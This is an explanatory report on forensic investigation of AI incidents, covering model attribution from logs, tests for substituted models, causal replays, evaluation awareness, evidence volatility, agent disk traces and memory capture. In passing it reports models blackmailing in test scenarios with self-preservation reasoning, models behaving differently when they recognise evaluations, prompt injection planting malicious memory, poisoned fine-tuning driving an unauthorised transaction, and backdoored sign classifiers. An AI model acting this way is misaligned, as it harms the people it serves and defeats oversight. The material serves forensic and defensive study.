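Each probability is conditional on the context and all earlier tokens, so the sum is valid even though the words in a sentence depend on one another. The unit of a natural logarithm is the nat. If A predicts the text better by an average of 0.05 nats per token, it gives each token about 5 per cent more probability than B does. Over 200 tokens the advantage adds up to 10 nats, and

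*e*<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22,000

The text is about 22,000 times as probable under A as under B. That is strong evidence from a small difference, but successive versions of a model may differ by much less. At 0.001 nats per token, the investigator would need 10,000 tokens to reach the same ratio. A single token provides very little evidence. If A gives "pay" a probability of 3 per cent and B gives it 2 per cent, the ratio is only 1.5.

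The probability that A wrote the text depends on other evidence as well as the ratio. If routing records had already made B a thousand times more likely than A, the combined odds would be about 22 to 1 in favour of A. An untested third version might also fit better than either.

The calculation also assumes that the investigator has the right context. Suppose the reconstructed context lacks one hidden instruction, and the omission lowers A's score by 0.1 nats per token more than B's. A's advantage of 0.05 nats per token then becomes an equal disadvantage, and the log favours B by 22,000 to 1. Rounding matters much less. If it randomly shifted the difference between A's and B's scores by about 0.05 nats on each token, the shifts would mostly cancel over 200 tokens and typically change the ratio by a factor of about two.

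The calculation should also include the sampling settings, which can expose a bad record. For example, top-*p* sampling with a total of 0.95 would have ruled out "pay". If a log contained "pay" alongside that setting, then the setting, the context, the weights or the log itself would be wrong. Rounding could explain a token just outside the cut-off, but here it would have to shift the gap between the two scores by about 0.5, roughly eight times the typical difference between GPU types.

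### Checking a log against the weights

Researchers have developed this kind of scoring mainly to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise, for example by running a 4-bit version when the customer has paid for full precision.

The earlier approach compared samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. For each pair of replies to a prompt they count the positions at which the text matches, and then compute

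*D* = (average match within the service's replies) + (average match within the trusted replies) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, *D* should be close to zero. With an average of ten replies per prompt on about 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 per cent). It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 as different from the weights that Meta had released.

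The test needs many fresh replies, so it describes the service on the day of the test and cannot be used to examine a single past answer. A pass is also weak evidence that the provider is serving the model faithfully. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that the test compares only the sampled replies and does not certify faithful service.

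Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, make better use of a logged answer by also using the random seed. Many services pick the token with the highest score after adding random noise, and a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same noise. The verifier runs the trusted weights over the logged text once, works out which token should have won at each position and compares it with the logged one. If the two differ, the gap is

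*d* = (*z*<sub>v</sub> + *Tg*<sub>v</sub>) − (*z*<sub>c</sub> + *Tg*<sub>c</sub>)

where *z* is the model's score, *g* is the noise, *T* is the temperature, v is the verifier's token and c is the logged one. Rounding at a near tie produces a small gap. A wrong model or a bug tends to produce more gaps and larger ones.

Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. A slightly wrong set-up often matched on more than 95 per cent, however, so the method has to average the gaps over many tokens. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up scores worse than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, were:

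| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache reduced to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

An AUC of 0.999 can overstate how reliable a check is, because it averages over every possible threshold. When the researchers allowed no more than 1 per cent false alarms, the figure for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and for the 8-bit cache to 0.587. The standard average barely detected the small temperature change, although a variant that concentrates on the largest gaps did better on another subtle fault. A long agent transcript may contain enough text for these checks, but a two-line reply will reveal only large errors.

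If nobody recorded the seed, the verifier can instead check the average log probability of the logged tokens. Detecting some faults this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text as with the seed, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Two of the providers that diverged most were using an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. An investigator who saw only the scores might have accused them of serving the wrong weights.

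Some verification schemes record compressed samples of the model's internal calculations along with the text. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, these samples prove only that the model produces those values when it processes the text. A forger could write any text, run it through the genuine model and save the matching values. Checking the tokens against the sampling seed makes forgery harder, because only a few tokens at each position would be consistent with the random noise generated from that seed. This protection fails if the forger can choose the seed afterwards or run the genuine model on an invented prompt.

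*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) replaces the statistical comparison with an exact one. If the operator recorded the hardware, software and batch sizes, a verifier can recompute the model's internal values bit for bit, and any mismatch means some part of the record is wrong. The verifier doesn't need the same chips. A program running on ordinary processors exactly reproduced calculations from four types of Nvidia GPU in the parts of the model it compared. The method fails for some models with integer-quantised weights, because their code adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. It also covers only the calculation of the scores, so the random draw needs its own record.

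The other direction assumes that the customer has nothing except the returned text. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies score each reply under the advertised weights and ask whether it is more surprising than that model's own replies tend to be:

*A* = Σ<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σ<sub>t</sub> σ<sub>t</sub>²)

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the surprise of token *t*, which is its negative log probability, and *H*<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub>² are the mean and variance of surprise under the model's distribution at that position. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the replies together, so the method first finds the temperature that best centres the whole set, then counts the replies with *A* above 3.

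The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest services. When a provider swapped in another model for a tenth of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the swap. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and a rank-based test had no power against this partial substitution, but Gao and colleagues had designed Model Equality Testing for changes to a whole service.

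API-TAIL evaluates a service across 200 replies, and its developers say partial substitution can't be detected from any single response. When the incident is a single payment, a verifier who has the seed and the full context is in a much stronger position than one who has only the text.

### Testing a cause by changing one thing

Once a replay reproduces the payment at a measurable rate, the investigator can test what affects that rate. They remove the fraudster's email, keep everything else the same, run the model many times and compare the payment rates with and without the email. Then they put the email back and change something else, such as the instruction about new bank details.

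Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this procedure. Their system, CHIVE, generates 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour and then runs five to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and generating new responses each time. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, the model's explanation gave the output of randomNum(10, 2) as numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested a range. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in one of 30 responses.

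That is convincing evidence that the names mattered. The researchers rely on the measured change in each experiment but do not treat CHIVE's explanations as established, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit may change several things at once. Some outputs also shift for no apparent reason after any small rewording, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna. The investigator should therefore include harmless edits as a control, for example replacing the fraudster's email with an ordinary letter of the same length.

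Thirty runs were enough because the effect was very large. A wrongful payment that occurs in 3 per cent of runs would appear about once in 30, so its absence from the next 30 would not show that anything had changed. The investigator needs about 765 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone, though all three had helped in earlier studies of models with deliberately implanted behaviour.

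A model's own explanation is an unreliable guide to why it acted. *Why Did My Model Do That?* investigates a model that sometimes disclosed a company's problems when writing an email about the company's funding. The model gave several motives at once. It disclosed less often to a reporter (29 per cent) or a regulator (23 per cent) than to people with money at stake, which showed that ethics was not its only motive. Yet removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect of any change, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

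Macar and colleagues reached a similar result with models that blackmail someone in a test scenario. The models' reasoning sometimes included sentences about self-preservation, but resampling showed that those sentences had little effect on whether blackmail followed. Inserting hand-written sentences into a model's reasoning also had small and unstable effects. It worked better to generate many continuations and select one in which the model itself had produced the desired kind of sentence. Investigators should be cautious about treating the outcome of a replay with hand-edited reasoning as proof of a cause.

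These experiments measure what tends to happen, while a court may want to know whether the email caused this particular payment. Beckers (2026) notes that nobody can go back and put a different question to a model on a past occasion. The rates can still support a conclusion about a single payment. Suppose the model pays in 30 of every 1,000 runs with the email and in one of every 1,000 without it. At most one of those 30 payments would have happened anyway, so at least 29 depended on the email. If the reconstruction is accurate and nothing else distinguishes Tuesday's payment from those 30, the probability that it depended on the email is at least about 97 per cent. An investigator who has the original seed could also remove the email from the prompt and rerun it with the same random noise, but once the text changes, the noise falls on different words.

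### Whether the model recognises the replay

A model might behave differently in a replay because it can tell that it is in a laboratory. Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

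The evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such edits had small effects at most. According to work summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one without the other. An outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

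A faithful replay has an advantage over an invented test because the model has no basis for distinguishing it from the original incident. The model receives only the text in its context window, and in a faithful replay every token up to the decision is the same as on Tuesday. Anything in that text that suggests a test was also there on Tuesday. The model may recognize the replay if the reconstruction introduces a difference, such as Friday's date, a bank account with an obviously fake name or a tool that returns an error.

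Williams and colleagues found that replays of real conversations produced rates of apparent test awareness much closer to those in live traffic than traditional evaluations did. The replays were again weakest when they involved tools. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the work said that tool errors and unexpected file changes can prompt a model to mention being tested, in real use as well as in simulations.

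An investigator can compare how often the model mentions a test in the replays and in the service's ordinary logs. A much higher rate in the replays suggests something in the reconstruction looks artificial. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions about the same comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a more direct check, asking the model to distinguish evaluation transcripts from real ones. If it can't distinguish the investigator's replays from the service's logs, test recognition is a less likely explanation for the results.

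A replay is least likely to differ from the incident when it starts from the logged context and ends at the assistant's next action. After that, the investigator has to guess what the bank or the supplier database would have returned, and each guess makes the replay less like the incident.

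## What disappears from a deployed system, and in what order?

Replays and scoring need records of the incident, and some last less than a second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The idea comes from RFC 3227, but the paper's ranking follows the stages of running and training a model instead of the parts of a computer. The middle column below applies this ranking to the invoice case.

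| Level | What it could show about Tuesday | How it disappears, or who can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory, including the KV cache | The text the model was processing and its calculations when it chose "pay" | Other work overwrites it within or between requests. Capturing it usually requires tools installed beforehand |
| 2. Context window | Whether the model received the fraudster's email and any instruction to hold payments | It usually goes when the request ends, unless the service logged it |
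| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | The exact payment command and the bank's reply | It goes on delivery, unless someone was capturing traffic |
| 4. The server's ordinary memory | Which step the agent had reached | Investigators can copy it while the software runs, but have few tools for interpreting an agent's data |
| 5. Serving logs | Which version and server handled the request | Logs are easy to copy if they exist, but the operator may not have switched them on |
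| 6. Retrieval store, the documents that the assistant can search | Which supplier records it could have found | It changes as people add, remove or re-index documents |
| 7. Records of tool calls, and the agent's saved memory | What the agent did, and what notes it had from earlier sessions | They exist only if the agent's software saves them |
| 8. Weights | How likely the model was to pay, given the inputs | They are stable, and whoever holds them can copy them |
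| 9. Training data and training records | Whether someone had trained the model to trust such emails | They are the most stable, but usually stay with the developer |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. They call the procedure built on this ranking by volatility "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and it has not yet been tested across a set of real investigations.

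None of the ranking's nine levels clearly covers the serving software and its settings, which caused the faults in Anthropic's Claude service in 2025. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell investigators to collect and freeze configuration but don't say how urgently. An operator can change a temperature setting or a routing rule at any moment, so investigators should probably copy such settings early.

The same information is often at several levels at once. On Tuesday the fraudster's email was in accelerator memory and in the context window. It may also have been in a log, and it is probably still in the company's mailbox on Friday. The mailbox copy preserves the wording, but the investigator needs another record to show that the model received the email.

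### Evidence that exists only if someone was recording

Most evidence at the first three levels survives only if someone had set up logging or capture before the incident. The weights and training data last much longer, but the provider usually keeps them and the customer can't access them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion". A customer who discovers a wrongful payment has to work with whatever logs, documents and agent records remain from the levels in between.

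They add that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get. This is true if someone poisoned the training data, but less so in the invoice case or in most incidents that companies have explained publicly, where the cause was a prompt, a routing error or other software around the model. A company that writes its own prompts and runs its own agent software may have the best evidence itself, if it kept any.

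Some evidence at the first level may last longer than the ranking suggests. KV caches are worth recovering because they contain enough to reconstruct a conversation word for word, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of ways to protect agents' data. The survey describes a flaw, LeftoverLocals, that let one user of a shared GPU read cached data from another user's current or earlier session. *LMCache* (2025), which describes software for storing these caches, reports that among users who agreed to share statistics, a growing proportion of cached data no longer fitted in GPU memory, which gives operators more reason to move caches to other storage.

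Providers that keep caches for reuse can hold them for hours. As of November 2026, OpenAI's prompt caching documentation lists minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours for GPT-5.6 and later models. Caches for some older models can last up to 24 hours. Each reuse renews the 30-minute period, so an agent that keeps working may keep its cache from expiring. If an investigator stops the agent to protect the evidence, the cache could expire once that period ends.

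The minimum lifetime is mainly a pricing rule, however, and does not guarantee that the stored data will be available. The caches are on OpenAI's machines and may be encrypted, so a customer would need the company's help to recover one. By Friday, a cache from Tuesday would be older than all these periods, though OpenAI may keep entries longer than the minimum.

### Three levels of access to one incident

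Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain:

- *White-box access* covers the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer trained the model. The developer typically has it.
- *Grey-box access* covers the system around the model, such as logs, prompts, retrieval stores and tool records, but not the weights or training data. A company that uses another company's model typically has it.
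- *Black-box access* covers only inputs, outputs and behaviour that anyone can observe from outside. A regulator arriving after the event typically starts with it.

These types are simplified, and real access is often incomplete in ways they don't cover. The investigator in the invoice case has the weights on a drive but no logs or training data, and fits none of the types.

The paper applies the three types to an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, a history of customer conversations and a transaction tool with policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data (examples used to adapt the model after its main training), a corrupted document in the retrieval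 store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the controls on the transaction tool.

| | Advice firm | Model provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Can collect | Logs, prompts, customer history, retrieval store, records of tools and policy checks | The weights, fine-tuning data and training settings as well | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
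| Can preserve | A frozen copy of the retrieval store, and hashed and timestamped records | Signed copies of the weights and fine-tuning data | Transcripts and the version names it was given |
| Finding | The corrupted document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the recorded policy checks ran as configured | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but could come from the model or its inputs |
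| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

The regulator has to study a surrogate, a model that imitates the original's behaviour. It later learns that the provider has already updated the original. The firm then files an incident report that combines its own findings with the provider's and gives a confidence level for each claim.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose both the cause and the confidence levels, so the case illustrates their argument but does not test it. The provider's "high" confidence looks generous, because it comes from training data attribution, a set of methods for estimating which training examples influenced a behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that in large models these methods are often approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. Only the provider has the evidence for its conclusion, so the other two could not check it, whether the provider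 blamed the fine-tuning data, as it does here, or the firm's documents.

If the firm ran its test after the provider's update, the corrupted document may have failed to reproduce the steering because the model had changed. If the policy checks ran as configured and an unauthorised transaction still went through, either the configuration allowed it or the transaction avoided the checks. Poisoned training data could explain why the assistant attempted the transaction, but not why the firm's controls let it succeed.

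### What an agent leaves on a disk

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They message it through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and it can send email, edit files and run commands. A language model, often on a provider's servers, decides what it does. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied which traces of its activity an investigator could find afterwards.

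Gruber and Hilgert installed a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine and copied the disk. Then they performed one action, copied the disk again and compared the two images. They repeated this for installation, text and voice messages, calendar entries and other tasks. A program listed every file that had been created, deleted, renamed or edited, or had a new timestamp. After filtering out ordinary background activity, they read the remaining files and checked them against what they had asked the agent to do. Knowing which action preceded each change helped them work out what the same file would mean in a real case.

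They sorted the evidence into five groups:

| Group | What it can show | Main files in the version studied |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the model interpreted a request, if the provider returned its reasoning | Conversation transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | Which model, tools and permissions the agent had | openclaw.json and its backups, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md |
| Knowledge | What the agent had stored about its user and earlier work | MEMORY.md, USER.md, daily notes, a search database |
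| Communication | Who contacted the agent, through which app, and what they sent | Transcripts, channel settings, a folder of received media |
| Actions | Which commands it ran and which jobs it scheduled | Transcripts, cron/jobs.json, the cron/runs folder |

Gruber and Hilgert compared the five groups with earlier studies of Microsoft's AutoGen agent software and the ChatGPT mobile app to see whether the groups apply more widely. All the AI-specific items in those studies fit into one of the five. This check is preliminary because Gruber and Hilgert worked from the published lists and did not examine either system themselves.

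The transcripts were the richest source. Each tool call had an identifier that let an investigator match it to its result. Deleting a conversation only renamed its file and removed it from an index. But the transcripts can mislead. They include material that the user never saw, such as tool details. When the main agent handed part of its work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript recorded the instruction as coming from the "user", so an investigator might attribute it to a person.

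OpenClaw also wrote tool calls to separate runtime logs. A call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript may mean someone edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes the log files after 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives on Friday can't check Tuesday's transcript against them.

Gruber and Hilgert also found that OpenClaw did not save the context window it assembled for each request. It sometimes saved a list of the files it had added to the context, but the list could be missing or show only the latest state. They could recover older versions of some files from the transcripts, which recorded what the agent read and wrote. Changes the user made directly to a file would not appear there.

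According to OpenClaw's September 2026 logging documentation, the software's standard measurements of model calls record size and timing but not prompts or responses. An operator can turn on a debugging option that logs requests, with secrets removed and length capped. That would help with the second level of the ranking, but only for requests made after someone turned it on.

Gruber and Hilgert examined only files on disk, not main memory or network traffic, so their study covers roughly levels 5 to 7 of the ranking. The memory captures in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* do not fill this gap, because they did not involve an autonomous assistant. Gruber and Hilgert also worked on a single operating system and did not test how long the evidence lasts.

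Their list of file locations is already out of date. OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation still described transcripts as separate files. By October, according to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the software stored them in a database for each agent and kept the old folder for archives and files from earlier versions. An investigator following the list could open that folder, find genuine transcripts and miss the current ones.

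### The same request can leave different traces

Gruber and Hilgert's main result is that OpenClaw does not always handle a simple request for a reminder the same way. Sometimes the agent created a scheduled job, and sometimes it added the task to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of things to check periodically. Even when Gruber and Hilgert fixed everything they could control, they could not make OpenClaw behave identically in every run.

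An ordinary calendar program saves every reminder in the same place, so finding no entry there is some evidence that nobody created one. With OpenClaw, an empty list of scheduled jobs does not show this, because the agent may have recorded the reminder in the other file. Repeating the request in a laboratory doesn't show which the agent did, because the original agent could have edited the file even if the laboratory agent creates a scheduled job. The investigator therefore has to search every place where the agent could have recorded the task.

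Gruber and Hilgert identify three sources of variation:

- *Sampling.* The model can choose different reasoning and tools for the same prompt.
- *Context.* OpenClaw assembles the context from memory and workspace files that keep changing, so it may differ slightly between runs.
- *Timing.* Outside services may give different replies at different moments.

The study links the two kinds of reminder to differences in context. The user's request was identical, but the text the model received may have differed. The study shows that traces can vary, but it does not report how often each outcome occurred or how much each source contributed.

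Other evidence stayed the same from run to run, including the configuration files, the stored credentials, the folder layout and the general pattern in which OpenClaw created files. The evidence that varied came from the model and included its reasoning, the sequence of tools it used and the notes it wrote to memory. Investigators can therefore rely on a laboratory study to learn where OpenClaw keeps its settings, but for the agent's actions, a study can only list traces that might be there.

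### Whether memory outlasts logs

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank an agent's memory as less volatile than serving logs. OpenClaw fits this ranking for deletion, since it removes its runtime logs after a day and keeps its memory files. But memory can also change without disappearing, which is harder to notice than a missing log because the altered file still looks complete.

OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, a documentation page from November 2026, describes a process that runs at 3 a.m. every night by default. It searches recent notes and conversations for information worth keeping. A language model then decides what to add, merge or replace in MEMORY.md, a file the agent receives as part of its instructions. The software rejects a rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the existing entries. The process would run three times between Tuesday afternoon and Friday afternoon. If each run removed the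 full quarter and added nothing, about 42 per cent of Tuesday's entries would remain (0.75<sup>3</sup>).

OpenClaw saves the previous version of the file in a database before each rewrite, so an investigator who knows about the database may be able to recover the older text. Copying the memory on Tuesday evening or switching off the nightly process would be safer.

Memory can also change during a conversation. When a conversation gets too long for the model, OpenClaw replaces the older messages in the context with a summary. Before that, it can run an extra turn, hidden from the user, that prompts the agent to save anything important. The transcript marks the summary and the first message that the model still received in full. Investigators need those marks because the model may have acted on a summary that left out an earlier warning.

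Software normally adds new tool records without changing old ones, while an agent may rewrite its notes in memory at any time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun nevertheless put tool records and memory on the same level. In OpenClaw, how long records last also depends on what started the task. *Store maintenance and retention* gives the defaults as of October 2026. After 24 hours, the software removes the separate conversation created for a scheduled job, but it keeps the job's run history for seven days. It archives most ordinary conversations after 30 days without activity.

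Those defaults can change with an update. In July, OpenClaw kept archives of deleted conversations for 30 days. By October it had dropped the age limit, though it could still remove archives to save disk space. The investigator should record which version was running and its retention settings.

Retrieval stores can also change after an incident. In the advice firm's case, an employee who found the corrupted document might delete it to protect customers, and a copy made the next day would show no sign of it. Even if every document stayed the same, rebuilding the search index could change which ones the assistant retrieved. The copy shows what the assistant could have retrieved at the time of copying, so the investigator needs a log of the retrieved text to establish what the assistant found during the incident.

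Developers can design an agent's memory so that changes to it leave evidence. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service that saves each change as a new version that nobody can edit, and records who made the change and when. These versions remain after someone deletes the memory. The session's event log also records what the agent reads, so an investigator can check whether the agent opened a particular note.

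This could matter in the invoice case if the fraud began before Tuesday. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection could make an agent save malicious text, which later sessions would treat as trusted memory. The fraudster's first email might have arrived the previous week and made the agent save a note that the supplier's new bank details were already approved. The version history could show which session wrote the note, and the investigator could then look for the email in that session's records.

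Anthropic keeps the versions in a memory store's history for 30 days, and recent ones for longer, but customers can export them to keep indefinitely. A customer can also remove the contents of an old version, for example to delete personal data, which leaves only the record of who changed it and when. Deleting the whole memory store deletes all its versions.

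## Can a running AI system be copied, and do the copied parts fit together?

Logs and version histories contain only what somebody arranged to save. To get anything else, such as the text a model is processing, an investigator has to copy the system while it runs. In the invoice case, that would have meant copying it on Tuesday afternoon. Live acquisition is more realistic in longer incidents, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted several days. It may also be the only way to get the latest weights of a model that keeps learning on a device in the field and hasn't saved them to disk.

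Copying a running AI system may fail because the system is too large, too busy or protected against reading. Even a completed copy may mislead the investigator if its parts come from different moments and don't fit together.

### Rebuilding a model from memory

Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, describe AiP, the predecessor of the ZEN tool, which rebuilds a neural network from a copy of a machine's memory. The process has four steps:

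1. *Copying.* The investigator copies the machine's main memory with LiME, a tool for Linux. A debugging feature of Nvidia's software then stops the Python program that runs the model and writes out that program's GPU memory.
2. *Finding the model.* AiP locates the Python program in the copy of main memory, and then Python's garbage collector, which keeps track of the program's objects. It goes through those objects until it finds one built like a neural network, with layers branching from a single root.
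3. *Matching the tensors.* The root object leads to each layer's name and shape, but often not to its weights. GPU memory holds the weights as plain numbers, with nothing to mark where one tensor ends and the next begins. AiP therefore searches main memory for records that match the layer's name and shape and contain a GPU address. The address gives the start of the tensor, and the shape gives its length.
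4. *Running the model elsewhere.* The old addresses are useless on another computer, so AiP copies the numbers into new arrays of the right shapes and puts them into an empty model with the same structure.

In one network, the first layer had the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, so AiP had to find 864 numbers. It found three candidate records for the layer and rejected two because they did not point to the GPU memory in use. Programs leave many such records behind, and in the worst case AiP had to discard 849 invalid tensors to recover one model.

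The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, covering five network designs under three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for neural networks. The largest had 94.6 million weights. AiP recovered every weight, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate on test data as the original. Recovery took one to 11 minutes for PyTorch models and 17 minutes to almost six hours for TensorFlow models, whose records are less directly linked.

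AiP also recovers the data most recently passed to the network's first layer. The researchers use this data to determine the network's input format. In a real case, if the investigator stopped the program before the next image arrived, the data might be the image that the network processed incorrectly.

### Finding a backdoor that appeared after release

The researchers' example is a self-driving car whose sign-recognition network keeps training on the road. The car passes its tests for backdoors before release, but later misreads a sign and crashes. An investigator can't explain the crash from the original weights if somebody has since poisoned the images the network learns from.

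To simulate the case, Oygenblik and colleagues kept training two networks, ResNet152 and MobileNetV1, on pictures of traffic signs. They added a trigger to 0, 6, 10 or 16 per cent of the pictures. The trigger was a patch, a pattern, a few altered pixels or a watermark, and it was meant to make the network classify the picture as a speed limit sign. They then trained the networks further on clean pictures, copied the memory and looked for the backdoor in two ways.

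The black-box method, AEVA, can only send pictures to the network and observe its outputs. It found none of the backdoors. Its highest anomaly score for the speed limit class was 2.57, below the 4 needed to report a backdoor. The white-box method, Neural Cleanse, examined the models that AiP had rebuilt. For each type of sign, it looks for the smallest change that makes the network classify pictures as that sign, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. It identified the speed limit class in every poisoned network, but also wrongly flagged a second class in four of them.

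The paper reports 32 correct detections, but its table shows only 24. The other eight of the table's 32 rows are for unpoisoned networks, in which neither method reported a backdoor. The paper also describes the black-box method, AEVA, as two orders of magnitude slower than Neural Cleanse, but the times in the table average 50 hours for AEVA and 89 minutes for Neural Cleanse, a factor of about 34. Including AiP's recovery time for the same networks lowers the factor to about 14 for ResNet152 and 21 for MobileNetV1.

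White-box testing still performs much better, although the researchers compared it with only one black-box method. Detecting a backdoor also does not prove that it caused the crash. In nine of the 24 poisoned networks, the trigger worked less than 13 per cent of the time, and in one of them it worked 1.3 per cent of the time. The investigator in the researchers' scenario therefore returns to the road to look for a sign with the trigger on it.

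In another experiment, the researchers copied the memory ten times at five-minute intervals and started poisoning the training data after the fourth copy. The trigger almost never worked in the first four copies. In the fifth it worked about 98 per cent of the time for MobileNetV2 and every time for ResNet152, and it kept working after the training data were clean again. The networks' ordinary accuracy hardly changed. An investigator with the whole series could date the attack to within five minutes, but one with only the last copy would find the backdoor without being able to tell when it appeared.

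### From one graphics card to a large service

The models in AiP's tests ran on a single consumer graphics card. The largest took up about 380 megabytes at four bytes per weight. A language model of 140 gigabytes is about 370 times as large, so a service has to divide it among several accelerators. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replica, or one running instance of a model, typically spans between several and dozens of GPUs. An investigator would have to copy the memory of all of them and join the pieces of each layer, which AiP's tests did not cover.

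For most commercial language models, this would also be a slow way to obtain files that the operator already has. A live copy is mainly useful for what Saereesitthipitak and colleagues call request state, which depends on users' traffic. Request state includes the KV cache and the scheduling software's records of which request is using which part of the cache.

Engineers save a running program's state, called a checkpoint, so that they can restart the program after a crash or move it to another machine. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combines a Linux checkpointing tool with Nvidia's cuda-checkpoint. It blocks new GPU work, waits for current work to finish, halts the program on the main processor, copies GPU memory into main memory and saves everything to disk. It has to halt work on both the GPU and the main processor because some programs, such as Ollama, restart a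 GPU task that stops responding, so an investigator who froze only the GPU could cause the program to destroy the evidence.

Checkpointing an eight-billion-weight Llama model during training on one H100 GPU took 77 seconds and paused the program for about 50 of them. The checkpoint was about 56 gigabytes, with 97 per cent of it from GPU memory. On an older A100, the pause lasted about two minutes. Restoring a checkpoint requires the same type and number of GPUs.

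The system worked on only one machine at a time, because cuda-checkpoint did not support the library that GPUs on different machines use to exchange data. *Foundry* (April 2026) found that Nvidia's checkpointing still could not be applied directly to inference distributed over several GPUs, because it could not handle memory shared between processes.

Other researchers have nearly eliminated the pause. Ordinary processors can detect when a program is about to change a piece of memory, so a copying tool can save the old contents first. GPUs lack this feature. *PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reproduces it in software by intercepting each command to the GPU and working out which memory the command will change. Starting a checkpoint then stops the program for less than a millisecond. Moving a running 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, with about 50 gigabytes of memory, to another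 GPU interrupted it for 0.4 seconds instead of 7.9. The system must already be intercepting commands when the copying starts, so an operator has to install it in advance.

### Copying a request before it finishes

Copying the KV cache of a busy service is harder. For long inputs, the cache can exceed 300 gigabytes, according to *GhostServe* (2026), and writing it to main memory or disk delays prompt processing. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) notes that pausing to save the whole cache stops the service from generating new text.

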